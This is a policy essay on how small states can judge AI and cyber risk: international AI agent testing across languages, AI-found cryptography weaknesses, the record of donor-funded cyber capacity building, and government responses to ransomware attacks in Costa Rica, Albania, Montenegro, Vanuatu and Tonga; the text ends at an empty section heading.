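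Singapore and its partners mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so a ministry should not treat the scores as product ratings. Seah and colleagues call the models A and B without naming them, so the results can't help anyone choose a chatbot. The work on testing methods is more useful. The developer of the smaller agent claims support for only three of the nine languages (English, French and Hindi), and the developer of one of the judge models claims support only for English. A country that wants to know how an agent behaves in Kiswahili therefore needs Kiswahili speakers to read the transcripts.

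Kenya gets quite a lot from its membership. Kiswahili was one of the nine languages, and Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran the main tests, so Kenya could take part without building a laboratory. The report credits 70 people, about eight per participant, though many were developing the method or working on the cyber strand. But membership does not replace access to unreleased models. Chatham House describes the network as "not designed for political action", and Kenya was not among the government partners that OpenAI named in July 2026.

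Singapore gains influence as well as knowledge, because other countries can come to use its methods routinely. It led the fraud and leakage tests, ran them on its own software, Moonshot, and wrote the instructions that the others used to mark the transcripts. In October 2026 its digital regulator launched a starter kit for organisations that want to test AI agents, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). If the kit is easy to adapt, a country like Ghana would need less programming to run its own tests.

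The network does not include China, India, any Latin American or Arab country, or any small island state except Singapore. Kenya is its only African member. Testing sometimes covers the languages of non-member countries anyway. The agent exercise included Hindi, Telugu and Farsi because the institutes had staff who knew them, but it did not include Spanish, Arabic or the Caribbean creoles. A country outside the network might get its language tested sooner by lending a fluent speaker to a member than by applying to join.

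### Two discoveries about encryption

Cryptography shows how much a ministry can do without experts. Much of the internet still uses RSA and elliptic curves, cryptographic methods that a large quantum computer could break. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has therefore approved replacements such as ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Their security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

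On 16 November 2026 Anthropic shared new AI-found results about lattices with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of specialists. Two weeks later the panel published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result was a faster quantum attack. Lattice systems contain blocks of size *n*. If an attack takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup>. The number of steps in Anthropic's attack grows roughly like *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, which in its simplest form rises only from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup>. Larger blocks therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

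The attack does not break the current standards, because the full formula also contains very large factors. The panel estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, many more than earlier attacks need. Stronger versions of the standards add blocks but keep *n* at 256, so the growth formula does not apply to them directly. The panel expected the attack to improve soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, use the highest security level they can, combine methods that rely on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a method quickly.

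A ministry without cryptographers could check some of this. Anthropic's proofs are in a form that a program called Lean can verify, according to The Record, so a competent programmer could confirm that the theorems hold. The ministry could also compare advisers with different interests. On the blog of the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also found in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timelines, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

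The ministry would have to trust the panel's guess about how soon the attack might improve, and its cost estimate, which the panel made with help from AI models. It is reassuring that four bodies agree, but they all judged the same results, and the field is small. Anyone who doubts the panel can still hire a cryptographer to read the published papers.

That was not possible with the other discovery. On 2 December the NSA (the US codebreaking agency) and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithms. Martin (2026) reported the next day in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief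 technology officer, called it new and valid but would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December, after separately finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet and reporting them to the US government. They said the post-quantum standards were unaffected, but withheld their methods. Britain had a classified briefing, while a ministry on the island would have had to rely on three press statements and a newspaper.

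Outsiders tried to work out which encryption methods were at risk. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA had told operators of the most sensitive US systems to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses that followed. The software maintainer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's list that an ordinary computer might be able to attack a common type of elliptic curve. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, while Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought such conclusions went further than the warnings justified. Soghoian also notes that NIST's statement of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice results. A busy official could easily have taken it as reassurance about everything.

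The ministry can plan without knowing which guess is right, because it has to replace RSA and elliptic curves in any case. Phones and browsers that update automatically will mostly change by themselves. The hard part is listing everything that won't, such as identity cards with old chips, the bank's link to its payment processor and network equipment that nobody has updated for years. The ministry can do this without a cryptographer, by going through the systems and calling each supplier. It could base its deadlines on the milestones that Singapore's central bank, the MAS, proposes for financial firms in its *Consultation Paper on Quantum-Safe Migration Guidance and Timelines for the Financial Sector* (2026).

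How quickly to move is harder to judge. The NCSC still wants the highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. Soghoian warns that a rushed change costs more and can take important systems down. A small ministry probably does best to install its suppliers' tested updates promptly rather than design its own emergency programme.

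Future discoveries may be even harder to check from abroad. Soghoian relays a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any further work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. Secrecy may keep criminals from learning about an attack for a while, but it also stops independent panels from assessing the attack for everyone else.

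### What travels and what doesn't

The argument for relying on foreign assessments is that the model is the same everywhere. If Mythos can take over a practice network in Britain, it can also do so when used from a laptop in Accra. Ghana could repeat the test, but its version would come later and probably be worse. A flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography is also the same in every country. Similarly, the vendor of a bank's software is better placed than a small state to test it.

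Assessments from abroad are a much weaker guide to the risks to local systems. The British range imitates a company's computer network, and nothing in the published description suggests that it includes mobile money or the short dial codes that Ghanaians use for banking. British testers have little reason to add these, or to test a tax portal that a local contractor wrote and that may be used nowhere else. The UN panel's finding suggests that assessments from abroad are also weaker for local languages.

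Reassuring results from other people's tests are riskier to rely on than alarming ones. A model that can break into one weak network can probably break into many others, so a ministry should act on that finding without repeating the test. A result showing that a model behaves safely covers only the languages, tools and systems in the test, which usually differ from those the country uses. A small state should use its limited testing time to check reassuring claims that matter locally, such as a supplier's promise that its banking chatbot won't reveal account details.

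### How large a national unit must be

A reader for one day a week and two part-time testers might be enough, but there is little evidence on how often a local test contradicts an assessment made elsewhere. The network could find out by publishing many models' pass rates in English and in each other language. With 158 tasks per language, the margin of error on the difference between two pass rates is up to about 11 percentage points. Cutting it to five points would take about 770 tasks. At ten minutes per transcript, one person could read that many in under four weeks. If the gaps were small for most languages, the reader alone would be enough for most countries. Large gaps that varied from model to model would justify permanent testers.

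Local systems need a separate test. The British institute, or a regional centre, could add a mobile money service and a badly patched government portal to its cyber range and run the same models again. If the models succeeded about as often as before, small states could leave cyber ranges to others. If the results were very different, countries with similar systems would have reason to share a team of specialists, because few of them could afford their own range.

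Neither experiment would show whether a national unit changes what a government does. Kenya and Tanzania might offer a rough comparison, since both use Swahili and only Kenya belongs to the network. Researchers could check whether Kenyan regulators warned their banks sooner than Tanzanian regulators did after the Mythos results in April, and whether Kenyan banks then patched faster. The two countries differ in many other ways, so researchers would need several such pairs to conclude much. But a unit is not worth having if its findings never speed up a patch or cancel a purchase.

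## Has donor-funded cyber capacity lasted?

Many small states would need donor money even for a part-time testing unit. Donors have paid for cyber teams, laws and training since the mid-2000s, but they mostly don't know how much of it still worked a few years after the money stopped. Evaluators have explained quite well why projects fail, but have seldom gone back to count the failures. Their evidence suggests that new laws and contacts between countries outlast trained staff, and that a one-off course has very little lasting effect.

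### Who has looked

For *Advancing Cybersecurity Capacity Building*, Hohmann, Pirang and Benner (2017) interviewed more than 40 experts and practitioners on behalf of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank. The German foreign office funded the research. One interviewee called donor coordination "a mess", and another thought one-off training courses "useless – full stop". Such interviews show what worries people in the field, but not how common the problems are. Hohmann and colleagues acknowledge that little was known about which programmes worked, especially from the recipients' side.

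The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) brings together governments, companies and other organisations to coordinate cyber aid. It set up a working group on incident response in 2018 and asked members what had helped or hurt their projects. GFCE's *Lessons Learned Cyber Incident Management Capacity Building* doesn't state how many projects the answers cover. The many complaints among the answers are more convincing because they came from members judging projects they had paid for or run.

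The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, spent two years examining American aid for fighting cybercrime. Its report, *Global Cybercrime* (2023), draws on interviews with officials from three departments and on a panel of seven experts from international bodies. The GAO found that the State Department had never evaluated the government's combined effort, and recommended that the department do so.

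The largest set of interviews comes from outside cyber security. *Capacity development in international aid* (Hagelsteen, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Lund University in Sweden, draws on interviews with 115 donors, experts, managers and recipients, and on documents from nine projects. It covers aid in general and disaster risk, but the complaints closely match those about cyber projects, so the problems probably come from how aid works rather than from anything specific to computers. Hagelsteen also found that recent research on the subject reaches much the same conclusions as studies from up to 40 years ago. Donors have known the lessons for a long time, so another list of them is unlikely to change much.

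None of these four studies compared countries that got help with similar countries that didn't. They may also miss some of the worst cases, because officials whose teams closed and who moved to other jobs are hard to find and interview.

### How projects fail

Hagelsteen describes seven types of failure:

1. Nobody assesses what the recipient already has.
2. The outside partner writes the plan.
3. Planning uses up the time and money, so nobody carries out the plan.
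4. The project consists only of short, isolated training courses.
5. A pilot works, but nobody extends it.
6. Nobody checks whether people can use their new skills.
7. Nobody helps the organisation keep those skills.

Most of these also happen in cyber projects, and each makes some sense from the donor's side. A donor official usually has a fixed budget, a deadline and a duty to show results. Finding out what a ministry already has can take months, so the official may be tempted to skip that step or arrive with a finished plan. Hohmann and colleagues found that recipients often wanted hands-on skills or equipment, while donors might be more interested in promoting particular laws or a model of internet governance.

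American police aid has the same bias. According to GAO, the FBI picks partner countries by their links to threats it prioritizes because they affect the United States. This is a reasonable way to protect Americans, but if the imaginary island's main problem is cloned-voice fraud against its own pensioners, it will rank low on the FBI's list, and any course it gets will probably be about something else.

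Donors also tend not to know what other donors are doing. Hohmann and colleagues heard of workshops held in quick succession for much the same people, and the experts on the GAO's panel said they might have to check four sources to learn what the US government was funding. In Southeast Asia, according to Barmpaliou and Pawlak, Japan set up a training centre in Bangkok in 2018, Singapore opened its own in 2019, and South Korea launched a programme to train experts across the region in 2023. Indonesia can presumably fill places at all three, but Brunei and Laos have far fewer officials to send.

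The island would have a harder time. If four donors each send three missions a year, and each mission occupies both cyber officers for three days, the officers together lose 72 working days, about a sixth of their year. Duplication does help in one way, though, since a country with three donors still has two when one leaves.

Strategies often go unused because a short grant leaves time to write one but not to carry it out. Hagelsteen's interviewees described projects in which assessment and planning took most of the time and budget, and no money followed to put the plans into practice. Rich governments also publish strategies without a plan for implementing them. In 2010 the GAO urged the White House to produce a global cyber strategy with specific activities, measures of success and deadlines. The strategy the White House published in 2011 had none of these. American agencies had enough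 staff to carry on anyway, but a ministry of six people would not.

Training fails when people can't use it at work. One of the GAO's experts had taught police officers who had no computers and no forensics lab with internet access. Some people get onto courses through political influence, and others return to bosses who won't let them try what they learned, so American trainers now often teach senior officials first. Hagelsteen cites a rule of thumb that people get 10 percent of their learning from courses, 20 percent from coaching and 70 percent from doing the work. The figures are too round to take literally, but people do learn to handle intrusions by doing it, and a small country's team may see only a few serious ones a year.

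Equipment often fails when the recipient has to take over the upkeep. Hagelsteen found that some donors plan their exit from the start and leave the government with bills that are unrealistic or low priorities. If the island gets a $60,000 monitoring system with annual maintenance at 20 percent of the price, it has to pay $12,000 a year, about an eighth of the combined pay of two officers on $50,000 each. A finance minister looking for savings could cut this without dismissing anyone, and nobody outside the team would notice until the next attack. Pilots often end similarly, because the donor pays for the first few districts and the government can't afford the rest.

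Trained staff leave because the training qualifies them for better jobs. State and Justice Department officials told the GAO that people often move to the private sector for better pay or positions. Others get promoted and don't pass on what they learned. If a quarter of trained staff leave each year, about four out of ten remain after three years (10 × 0.75<sup>3</sup> ≈ 4.2) and about two after five. At that rate, an island with two trained officers would have about a one-in-three chance of losing both within three years.

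How much capacity is lost when staff leave depends partly on whether one counts the ministry's skills or the country's. If the island's officer moves to the island's bank, the ministry loses a skill but the country keeps it, in a place that needs it. The country loses much more if the officer emigrates. Either way, a cyber project can do little to stop officers leaving, since it cannot raise civil service pay. The GFCE notes that many response teams have small budgets and weak hiring practices, and that public-sector reforms to fix these can take years.

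A response team can also keep its staff and still have little to do, because nobody trusts it. The GFCE gives the example of a team inside an intelligence agency, which companies may not want to call. A team inside a regulator has a similar problem if the regulator can fine a bank for an incident the bank has just reported. Some countries define "security incident" so broadly that it includes offensive speech, and outsiders who train response teams there may be helping with censorship.

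Finally, donors use this aid for foreign policy. *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*, a Just Security essay by a former president of the GFCE, explains that American money for coordination in the Western Balkans was partly meant to counter Russia, and that similar money in the Pacific and Southeast Asia was meant to limit Chinese interference. In a 2019 plan, the White House told the State Department to align more partners with American cyber foreign policy. Hohmann and colleagues add that such projects can open markets for the donor's companies.

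Aid given for these motives can stop when the donor's policy changes, however well the project is going. But a lasting interest can also keep a donor funding the work. Australia has such an interest in the Pacific islands because they are nearby, as Singapore does in Southeast Asia, so a small state may do better with a nearby donor than with a richer one far away.

The same failures recur because donors answer to their own governments more than to recipients. Hagelsteen's interviewees described pressure to spend the whole budget by the end of the financial year, and one warned of the corruption risk when officials "push money out the door in December". This pressure favours week-long workshops over salaries that start small and run for ten years.

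### Why nobody can give a success rate

Britain has been one of the more active donors, so its programme is a fair test of how well donors measure results. The UK government's *Cyber & Tech Security Programme* puts the programme's size at £29.4 million from 2018 to 2022, of which £22.9 million counted as official development aid. The total comes to about £7 million a year, spread over many countries.

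British officials then reviewed their 2023–24 work. The *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)*, on work in African countries including Kenya and Nigeria, reports that the programme delivered almost all of its outputs and had begun independent monitoring. The *CSSF Annual Review (23/24)*, on the global programme, records full delivery and eleven "change stories". Outputs are things a project produces, such as workshops, while outcomes are the changes that follow, such as a team handling incidents it used to miss. The change stories may be true but come only from places where the work went well.

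GFCE members say that counting meetings with the recipient is not much use by itself, and that donors would rather measure outcomes but rarely can without staying for a long time. *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation*, from Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), explains that the field has not agreed on what kinds of project exist, whom they are meant to help, what should change as a result, or which data and methods would show that change.

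At a 2023 conference in Accra, Ghana, governments and aid organisations promised to measure results better. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre had shared a working paper on the problem beforehand and planned to publish a revised version (GCSCC, 2024). But it warned that it probably couldn't finish all the work without more money or help from others. Donors that have paid for many workshops should be able to fund this work too.

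Repeat maturity assessments come closest to a before-and-after test. The best-known method, Oxford's, covers five areas, including policy, laws, public awareness and technical standards. OCSC, an Australian centre that works with Pacific island states, describes a cycle in which assessors grade a country and make recommendations, which the government reviews. The two sides then write a plan, donors carry out projects, and assessors grade the country again.

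A higher grade on a repeat assessment can show that an institution now exists, but it is much weaker evidence that aid created it. The ministry may have hired good staff for its own reasons, or an attack may have persuaded the cabinet to spend money. Assessors also rely heavily on documents and meetings with local officials, so a new strategy that nobody follows could raise the grade. A country can also move up a stage while attackers improve faster than it does.

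Evaluators may also have an interest in the result. OCSC helps write the plans and offers to evaluate the projects that follow, so it may judge work it helped to design. Combining these roles makes sense in a region with few specialists, but the independence conditions that AI evaluators have proposed for themselves would rule out some of these arrangements.

Rich countries also tend to have strong cyber institutions whether or not anyone helps them, so a simple comparison of countries mainly shows the effect of national income. A better study would compare countries with similar incomes over the same period. If countries that got help rose from an average stage of 1.8 to 2.4, and equally poor countries without help rose from 1.8 to 2.2, the help could account for at most 0.2 of the 0.6 improvement.

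Even that 0.2 could be misleading, because donors don't choose countries at random. Hohmann and colleagues advise them to work with governments that have already shown commitment, which would probably have improved more than others even without aid. The FBI could introduce the opposite bias by picking countries where the threats are worst. Adjusting for income will not isolate the effect of aid until researchers also agree on what counts as a project and how to measure its results.

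The most informative official evaluation is one that GAO asked the State Department to do. Finished in June 2025, it covered cybercrime projects active from 2019 to 2023. According to GAO, it found significant progress on three of four goals, including getting partner countries to adopt cybercrime laws and to join treaties and information-sharing networks. The fourth goal was enforcement. Arrests, seizures and convictions rose in a few priority countries, but the evaluators focused on how the programme could improve. The bureau that ran the projects also did the evaluation, so its positive findings call for some caution, more than its negative ones do.

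### What the successes share

That pattern is plausible because a parliament has to pass a law only once, and the law remains in force after the official who drafted it leaves. Enforcement, however, needs trained investigators every year, so a donor should not treat a new law as proof that a country can enforce it.

Some of the better-regarded projects have lasted a long time. By 2017 the Organization of American States had spent more than a decade helping its members set up response teams and write strategies, which Hohmann and colleagues considered a success. Several of their experts also praised a joint project of the Council of Europe and the EU that helps police and courts apply the Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty. The praise comes from people in the same small field, but the project had a clear advantage because everyone was working from the same legal text.

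The GFCE's members liked a much smaller idea, the roving adviser. Britain pays a few senior people who have set up response services at home to visit other countries, typically for three days at a time. APNIC, the body that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific, has a specialist who does similar work with new response teams. Unlike a one-off workshop, this brings the same person back, who remembers what the team was trying to do last time and knows whom to call in the next country. For the island this might be the best kind of help, since it takes little of the officers' time and still works if one of them resigns.

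Tonga, with about 100,000 people, is the real case most like the island. It received training and mentoring from a British-funded programme while it developed its national incident response strategy. The UK government's *Commonwealth island states collaborate to strengthen cyber security*, a case study from an independent assessment, also credits the programme with ties between Tonga and other Commonwealth countries that both sides found useful. The programme ran from 2018 to 2020, so the case study describes a good start but can't show whether the ties lasted.

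Some help doesn't depend on keeping local staff for years. Britain also pays Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation, for reports that warn national response teams about vulnerable equipment. The British review credits the reports with shortening the time that flaws in one kind of network equipment stayed open to attack. A new officer can use such a report in the first week. The donor doesn't have to train anybody to collect the data, but somebody still has to read the report and contact the organisation at risk, such as a bank.

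Most of these successes involve a long relationship and somebody local with a paid job. The GFCE recommends that donors get the recipient to commit to covering continuing costs such as salaries, and that trainees spend time working in another country's team. It also found that recipients accepted advice more easily when it wasn't tied to a supplier's products. All of this is plausible, but people tend to remember their long projects as the good ones. Donors are also more likely to stay where things are going well, so some of the long relationships may result from success rather than cause it.

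### Donors leave

Donor money for cyber capacity can disappear quickly. The United States, the largest donor government, closed USAID, its main aid agency, in mid-2025 and moved its remaining work to the State Department. USAID had jointly led an American programme for digital networks and cyber security abroad since 2018, and only a few months before it closed, Barmpaliou and Pawlak had listed it among the development agencies with a key role in cyber aid. The State Department had its own money for this work, including a fund Congress created in December 2023, but it was cutting back too. By October, Ma and Montgomery (2025) were urging the administration and Congress, in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, to restore the department's funding and staff for cyber diplomacy and capacity building.

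On 7 January 2026 the US government announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including the GFCE, which the United States had helped to found and steer and which by then had more than 260 members and partners. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, the government's official reasons were that the organisations were redundant, badly run, ineffective or opposed to American interests. It gave no separate reason for leaving the GFCE.

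The former GFCE president expects coordination between donors to become harder, and thinks some countries may turn to Russia or China for help. The former president helped launch the organisation, but ITIF's *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the lost coordination, even though the Washington think tank accepts the government's right to leave. The paper suggests replacing the GFCE's work through a small coalition with trusted European partners, a group within the G7, or a new body of senior American and allied officials. Rich countries would fill the seats in all three, so the island could at most receive whatever help they decided to send.

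The gap has only partly closed. The Netherlands had already promised several years of funding for the GFCE's secretariat, which helps keep it open. The EU has a cyber centre in the Dominican Republic for Latin America and the Caribbean, France helped set up schools in Senegal and the Western Balkans, and Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia run programmes in Asia and the Pacific. These donors began their work before the Americans cut theirs, so they are better described as remaining donors than as replacements. OpenAI's subsidised credit came later, but it pays for using models, not for the officers who would use them.

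### The scare over the CVE list

Small states also depend on help that isn't usually called aid, such as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known software flaw its own number. The flaw that the WannaCry worm used in 2017, for example, is CVE-2017-0144. When the island's CERT gets a warning with a CVE number, the bank can search for that number in its scanning software and its vendor's patch notes. Without these numbers, three companies could describe one flaw in three ways, and a bank with no specialists would have to work out whether it had one problem or three.

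The non-profit MITRE runs the list, and the US government pays for it through CISA, its civilian cyber security agency. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract might lapse. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* reported that the $57.8 million agreement was due to expire on 16 April, and that CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment. According to The Record, the money paid for the CVE website and about a dozen analysts.

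CISA says that it never lacked the money, that the problem was contract administration, and that the service never stopped. That may well be right, but if a contract problem at one American agency can threaten a list that most of the world uses, the list needs a second source of money.

Others quickly began to build alternatives. Luxembourg's response centre launched a decentralised system for numbering flaws, as The Stack reported, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. Several CVE board members set up a foundation, which wants a non-profit to take over the list, with several funders and international coordination, according to The Record. CISA refused to give up its leading role. In January 2026 the board heard that funding would not suddenly run out when the extension ended in March.

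The debate has since moved to Congress. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A law would make it harder to drop the list by accident, but it would also tie the list more closely to one government.

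One list with several funders is better for the island than several lists. A spare database is useful if the main one fails, but if the databases number the same flaw differently, somebody has to match the entries, and a two-person team has the least time to do it.

### Rules for aid on AI risk

Governments are now proposing the same kind of help for AI, and Guterres wants a global fund for it, so donors can still avoid repeating what went wrong with cyber aid. They should begin with the institutions a country already has. A small state with a CERT and a bank regulator rarely needs a separate AI institute, which would compete with them for the same few people. It may need one more person in the CERT and a manager with the authority to act on that person's warnings. Companies should be able to report AI incidents to someone who can't fine them.

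Donors should be willing to pay salaries for longer than feels comfortable. For two officers earning $50,000 a year each, a donor could pay the full salaries for five years, then 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent over the next four, and nothing in the tenth. Over the decade the donor would spend $700,000 and the government $300,000, and the finance ministry would get used to the cost gradually. This schedule suits countries that can eventually afford the posts, but the very smallest states may never be able to.

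AI courses will probably go out of date faster than cyber security courses did, because models' cyber abilities are growing so quickly that last year's slides describe much weaker attackers. AI skills are also in demand everywhere, so trained staff will be even harder to keep. It would be better to place one officer in a foreign testing institute for three months and then pay for a monthly call with its staff. When that officer leaves, the successor can join the calls straight away.

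Any free service that many countries rely on, such as translated safety tests or a public list of AI incidents, should have at least three funders and enough savings to run for a year. The funders should have different political interests, since governments that agree on everything might also leave together. Each should have to give a year's notice before it leaves. Having several funders would slow coordination, and some donors will dislike sharing the credit.

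Before a project starts, donors should also decide how to judge it and set aside money for the return visit that Hakmeh and colleagues propose. The test should be hard to pass with paperwork alone. A donor could agree with each team that a realistic but harmless report will arrive at some point, then send it on a Saturday night and see how long someone takes to answer.

Donors could find out whether the aid made the difference at little extra cost. If 20 countries apply and a donor has money for ten, it can draw lots to decide which go first, then test all 20 teams before the second ten begin. Suppose eight of the first ten answer within an hour, and only three of the others do. A gap that wide would still arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, so one round wouldn't be enough. Several donors would have to run the same test and publish the results.

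## Do response teams and neighbours help when an attack comes?

In 2022, cyberattacks disabled important government systems in Costa Rica, Albania, Montenegro and Vanuatu, and foreign governments helped all four countries. Most of the help came from individual friendly governments rather than regional networks, and it did more to repair damage than to prevent it. How fast a country recovered seems to have depended a good deal on how well it had prepared.

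### Costa Rica in 2022 and 2024

On 11 April 2022 the criminal group Conti broke into the network of Costa Rica's finance ministry. According to the security firm AdvIntel, it used a stolen login for the VPN, the secure connection staff use to reach the network from outside. The group then spread ransomware, which scrambles files so that criminals can charge to unlock them, and demanded $10 million.

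*The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response* (Lostri and Wood, 2023) describes how slowly news of the attack reached other parts of Costa Rica's government. The science ministry, which leads on cyber security, found out on 17 April, after it and the national response team came across Conti's boast on the dark web. By then the finance ministry had been dealing with the attack for days. Jorge Mora Flores, then the science ministry's director of digital governance, blamed weak reporting rules and poor communication, which left other agencies little time to prepare. According to Mora's timeline, reported by Q Costa Rica, Conti tried to break into government bodies almost every day from 18 April to 2 May. The attacks affected 27 of them, nine severely.

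Mora's ministry called its contacts in Spain, Israel and the United States. Spain already had a cooperation agreement with Costa Rica, so it quickly donated 100,000 licences for software that blocks ransomware and sent a technical team. Israel supplied intelligence, the United States gave technical support, and Cisco and Microsoft provided free tools. By 8 May, when a new president took office, officials thought they had the attack under control.

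On 31 May a second group, Hive, used stolen passwords to attack the social security fund, which provides public health care. The fund had to take its systems offline. Mora thinks the change of government gave the criminals an opportunity, because the response teams did not carry over from one administration to the next. Foreign specialists could do little about this lack of continuity.

The finance ministry's and the fund's digital services were down for more than two months. The government had spent over $24 million on the response by June, and eight months after the attack it still had not restored everything. Traders probably lost far more. Local estimates of their losses run from $38 million a day to $125 million over two days, and importers waited ten days for a paper customs form. At the lower estimate, those ten days would have cost about $380 million, roughly sixteen times what the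 government had spent. Printing a form in advance would have cost very little, but it would have prevented only part of those losses because the paperwork was slow.

The United States offered Costa Rica $25 million in March 2023 to set up a national security operations centre (White House, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support*, 2023). The Tico Times later reported that a virtual centre was protecting the government's networks. The American military promised another $9.8 million for a centre in the security ministry by 2026 (U.S. Southern Command, *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security*, 2023). But more than a year after Conti broke in, auditors from the Contraloría General de la República (2023) found that the health ministry had no system for managing cyber risks.

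Criminals attacked the country again in November 2024, when ransomware hit the administrative systems of RECOPE, the state oil company. The intruders had got in through a deceptive email and stayed for several months. This time the science ministry sent its own experts and asked the US government for help, and an American team started work about 36 hours later. According to The Record's *Costa Rica refinery cyberattack was first deployment for new US response program*, the team stayed about ten days and the operation cost around $500,000. The team restored data from RECOPE's backups. Fuel deliveries backed up at petrol stations because staff had to process payments by hand, but the disruption lasted days rather than months.

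The two attacks aren't a fair comparison, because one hit a single company and the other hit 27 public bodies. Still, the Costa Rican minister credited the smoother response to the country's own measures, such as backing up important data to separate servers. The Americans brought the skills to use those backups but could not have made them after the attack.

### Albania and Montenegro

Hackers working for the Iranian state broke into computer systems in Albania through a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a program for sharing documents. Cyber agencies had already ranked the flaw among the most exploited of 2020, according to The Record. The hackers spent about 14 months inside, copying emails, and in July 2022 they launched ransomware and a "wiper", a program that destroys data.

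*Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), records that the attackers took down government websites and the e-Albania portal in a country that provides 95 percent of its government services online. The FBI investigated, and in September it and the US cyber agency, CISA, published the attackers' methods and traces in *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022). That helped other countries look for the same intruders, but it came about two months too late for Albania. If a few foreign specialists had spent a week searching Albania's servers in 2021, they might have done more good than any number who came after the data-wiping malware was used.

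Attackers hit Montenegro the following month. CyberScoop reported that they infected 150 workstations in ten state institutions, and that the state power company had reportedly switched to manual operation. France sent a team within days, on 27 August, and NATO's experts were in touch. FBI specialists were in the country by 1 September, but the attack was still going on. The minister in charge, Marash Dukaj, could not say when services would return, according to The Record's *FBI and French officials arrive in Montenegro to investigate ransomware attack*.

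Montenegro's officials also disagreed about whom to blame. CBS News' *Montenegro officials point fingers at Russia for massive cyberattack* reported that the national security agency accused Russia without giving evidence. Dukaj then blamed a criminal group called Cuba, according to Reuters' *Montenegro blames criminal gang for cyber attacks on government* (2022). Both could be true, since criminals sometimes work for states, but foreign teams need to know which kind of intruder they are looking for.

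### Vanuatu and Tonga

Vanuatu has about 315,000 people, close to the population of the state that wrote five paper fallbacks earlier. Its government network went down on 6 November 2022, probably after deceptive emails to the finance ministry. Some accounts date the first trouble to 30 October, when officials blamed bad weather, so the government may have lost a week before it began to respond.

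The ransomware attack on Vanuatu shut down government email, websites, office phones and emergency lines. Salaries came late, people could not pay their taxes, and the courts lost records. Hospitals postponed operations and then cancelled them, according to Islands Business' *Vanuatu ransomware attack a lesson for others*. Civil servants opened Gmail accounts and used their own phones.

Accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. The Vanuatu government's *Cyber Security in Vanuatu* gives a figure of over 11 days, which may mean the period when nothing worked. The prime minister said on 30 November that 70 percent of the servers were back. But The Diplomat's *Vanuatu Government Struggling Back Online After Cyberattack* (2022) found many officials still using personal email more than a month after the attack, and Islands Business reports that the rebuilding took several months.

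Australia was helping Vanuatu by 14 November, eight days after the network failed, and Australian specialists helped rebuild the network. Soon afterwards the two governments signed a security agreement that covered training, information sharing and joint responses to serious incidents. Lostri and Wood give detailed costs for Costa Rica but none for Vanuatu, whose government said little throughout.

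By 2025 Tonga had a national response team that had received some British-funded mentoring. On 15 June that year, ransomware shut down the health ministry's systems and disrupted the national health care network, according to NCSC New Zealand's *INC Ransom Affiliate Model Enabling Targeting of Critical Networks*. Australian specialists arrived four days later, The Record reported in *Tonga Ministry of Health hit with cyberattack*.

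Tonga refused to pay the $1 million ransom, and the Australians restored the system from backups. The health minister said this took two weeks, according to Kaniva Tonga's *Backup system accelerates Tonga health system recovery after cyberattack, says minister* (2025). But RNZ's *Little progress in Tonga battle to overcome cyber breach* (2025) reported that hospital staff were still relying on handwritten notes after three weeks, and RNZ's *Tonga's health system 'fully restored' after cyber attack with Australia's help* (2025) did not report a full recovery until 18 July. About a month is probably the safer figure. The backups could not undo the theft of data, and Talanoa o Tonga reported that four patients' records had appeared on the dark web.

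### What the regional networks did

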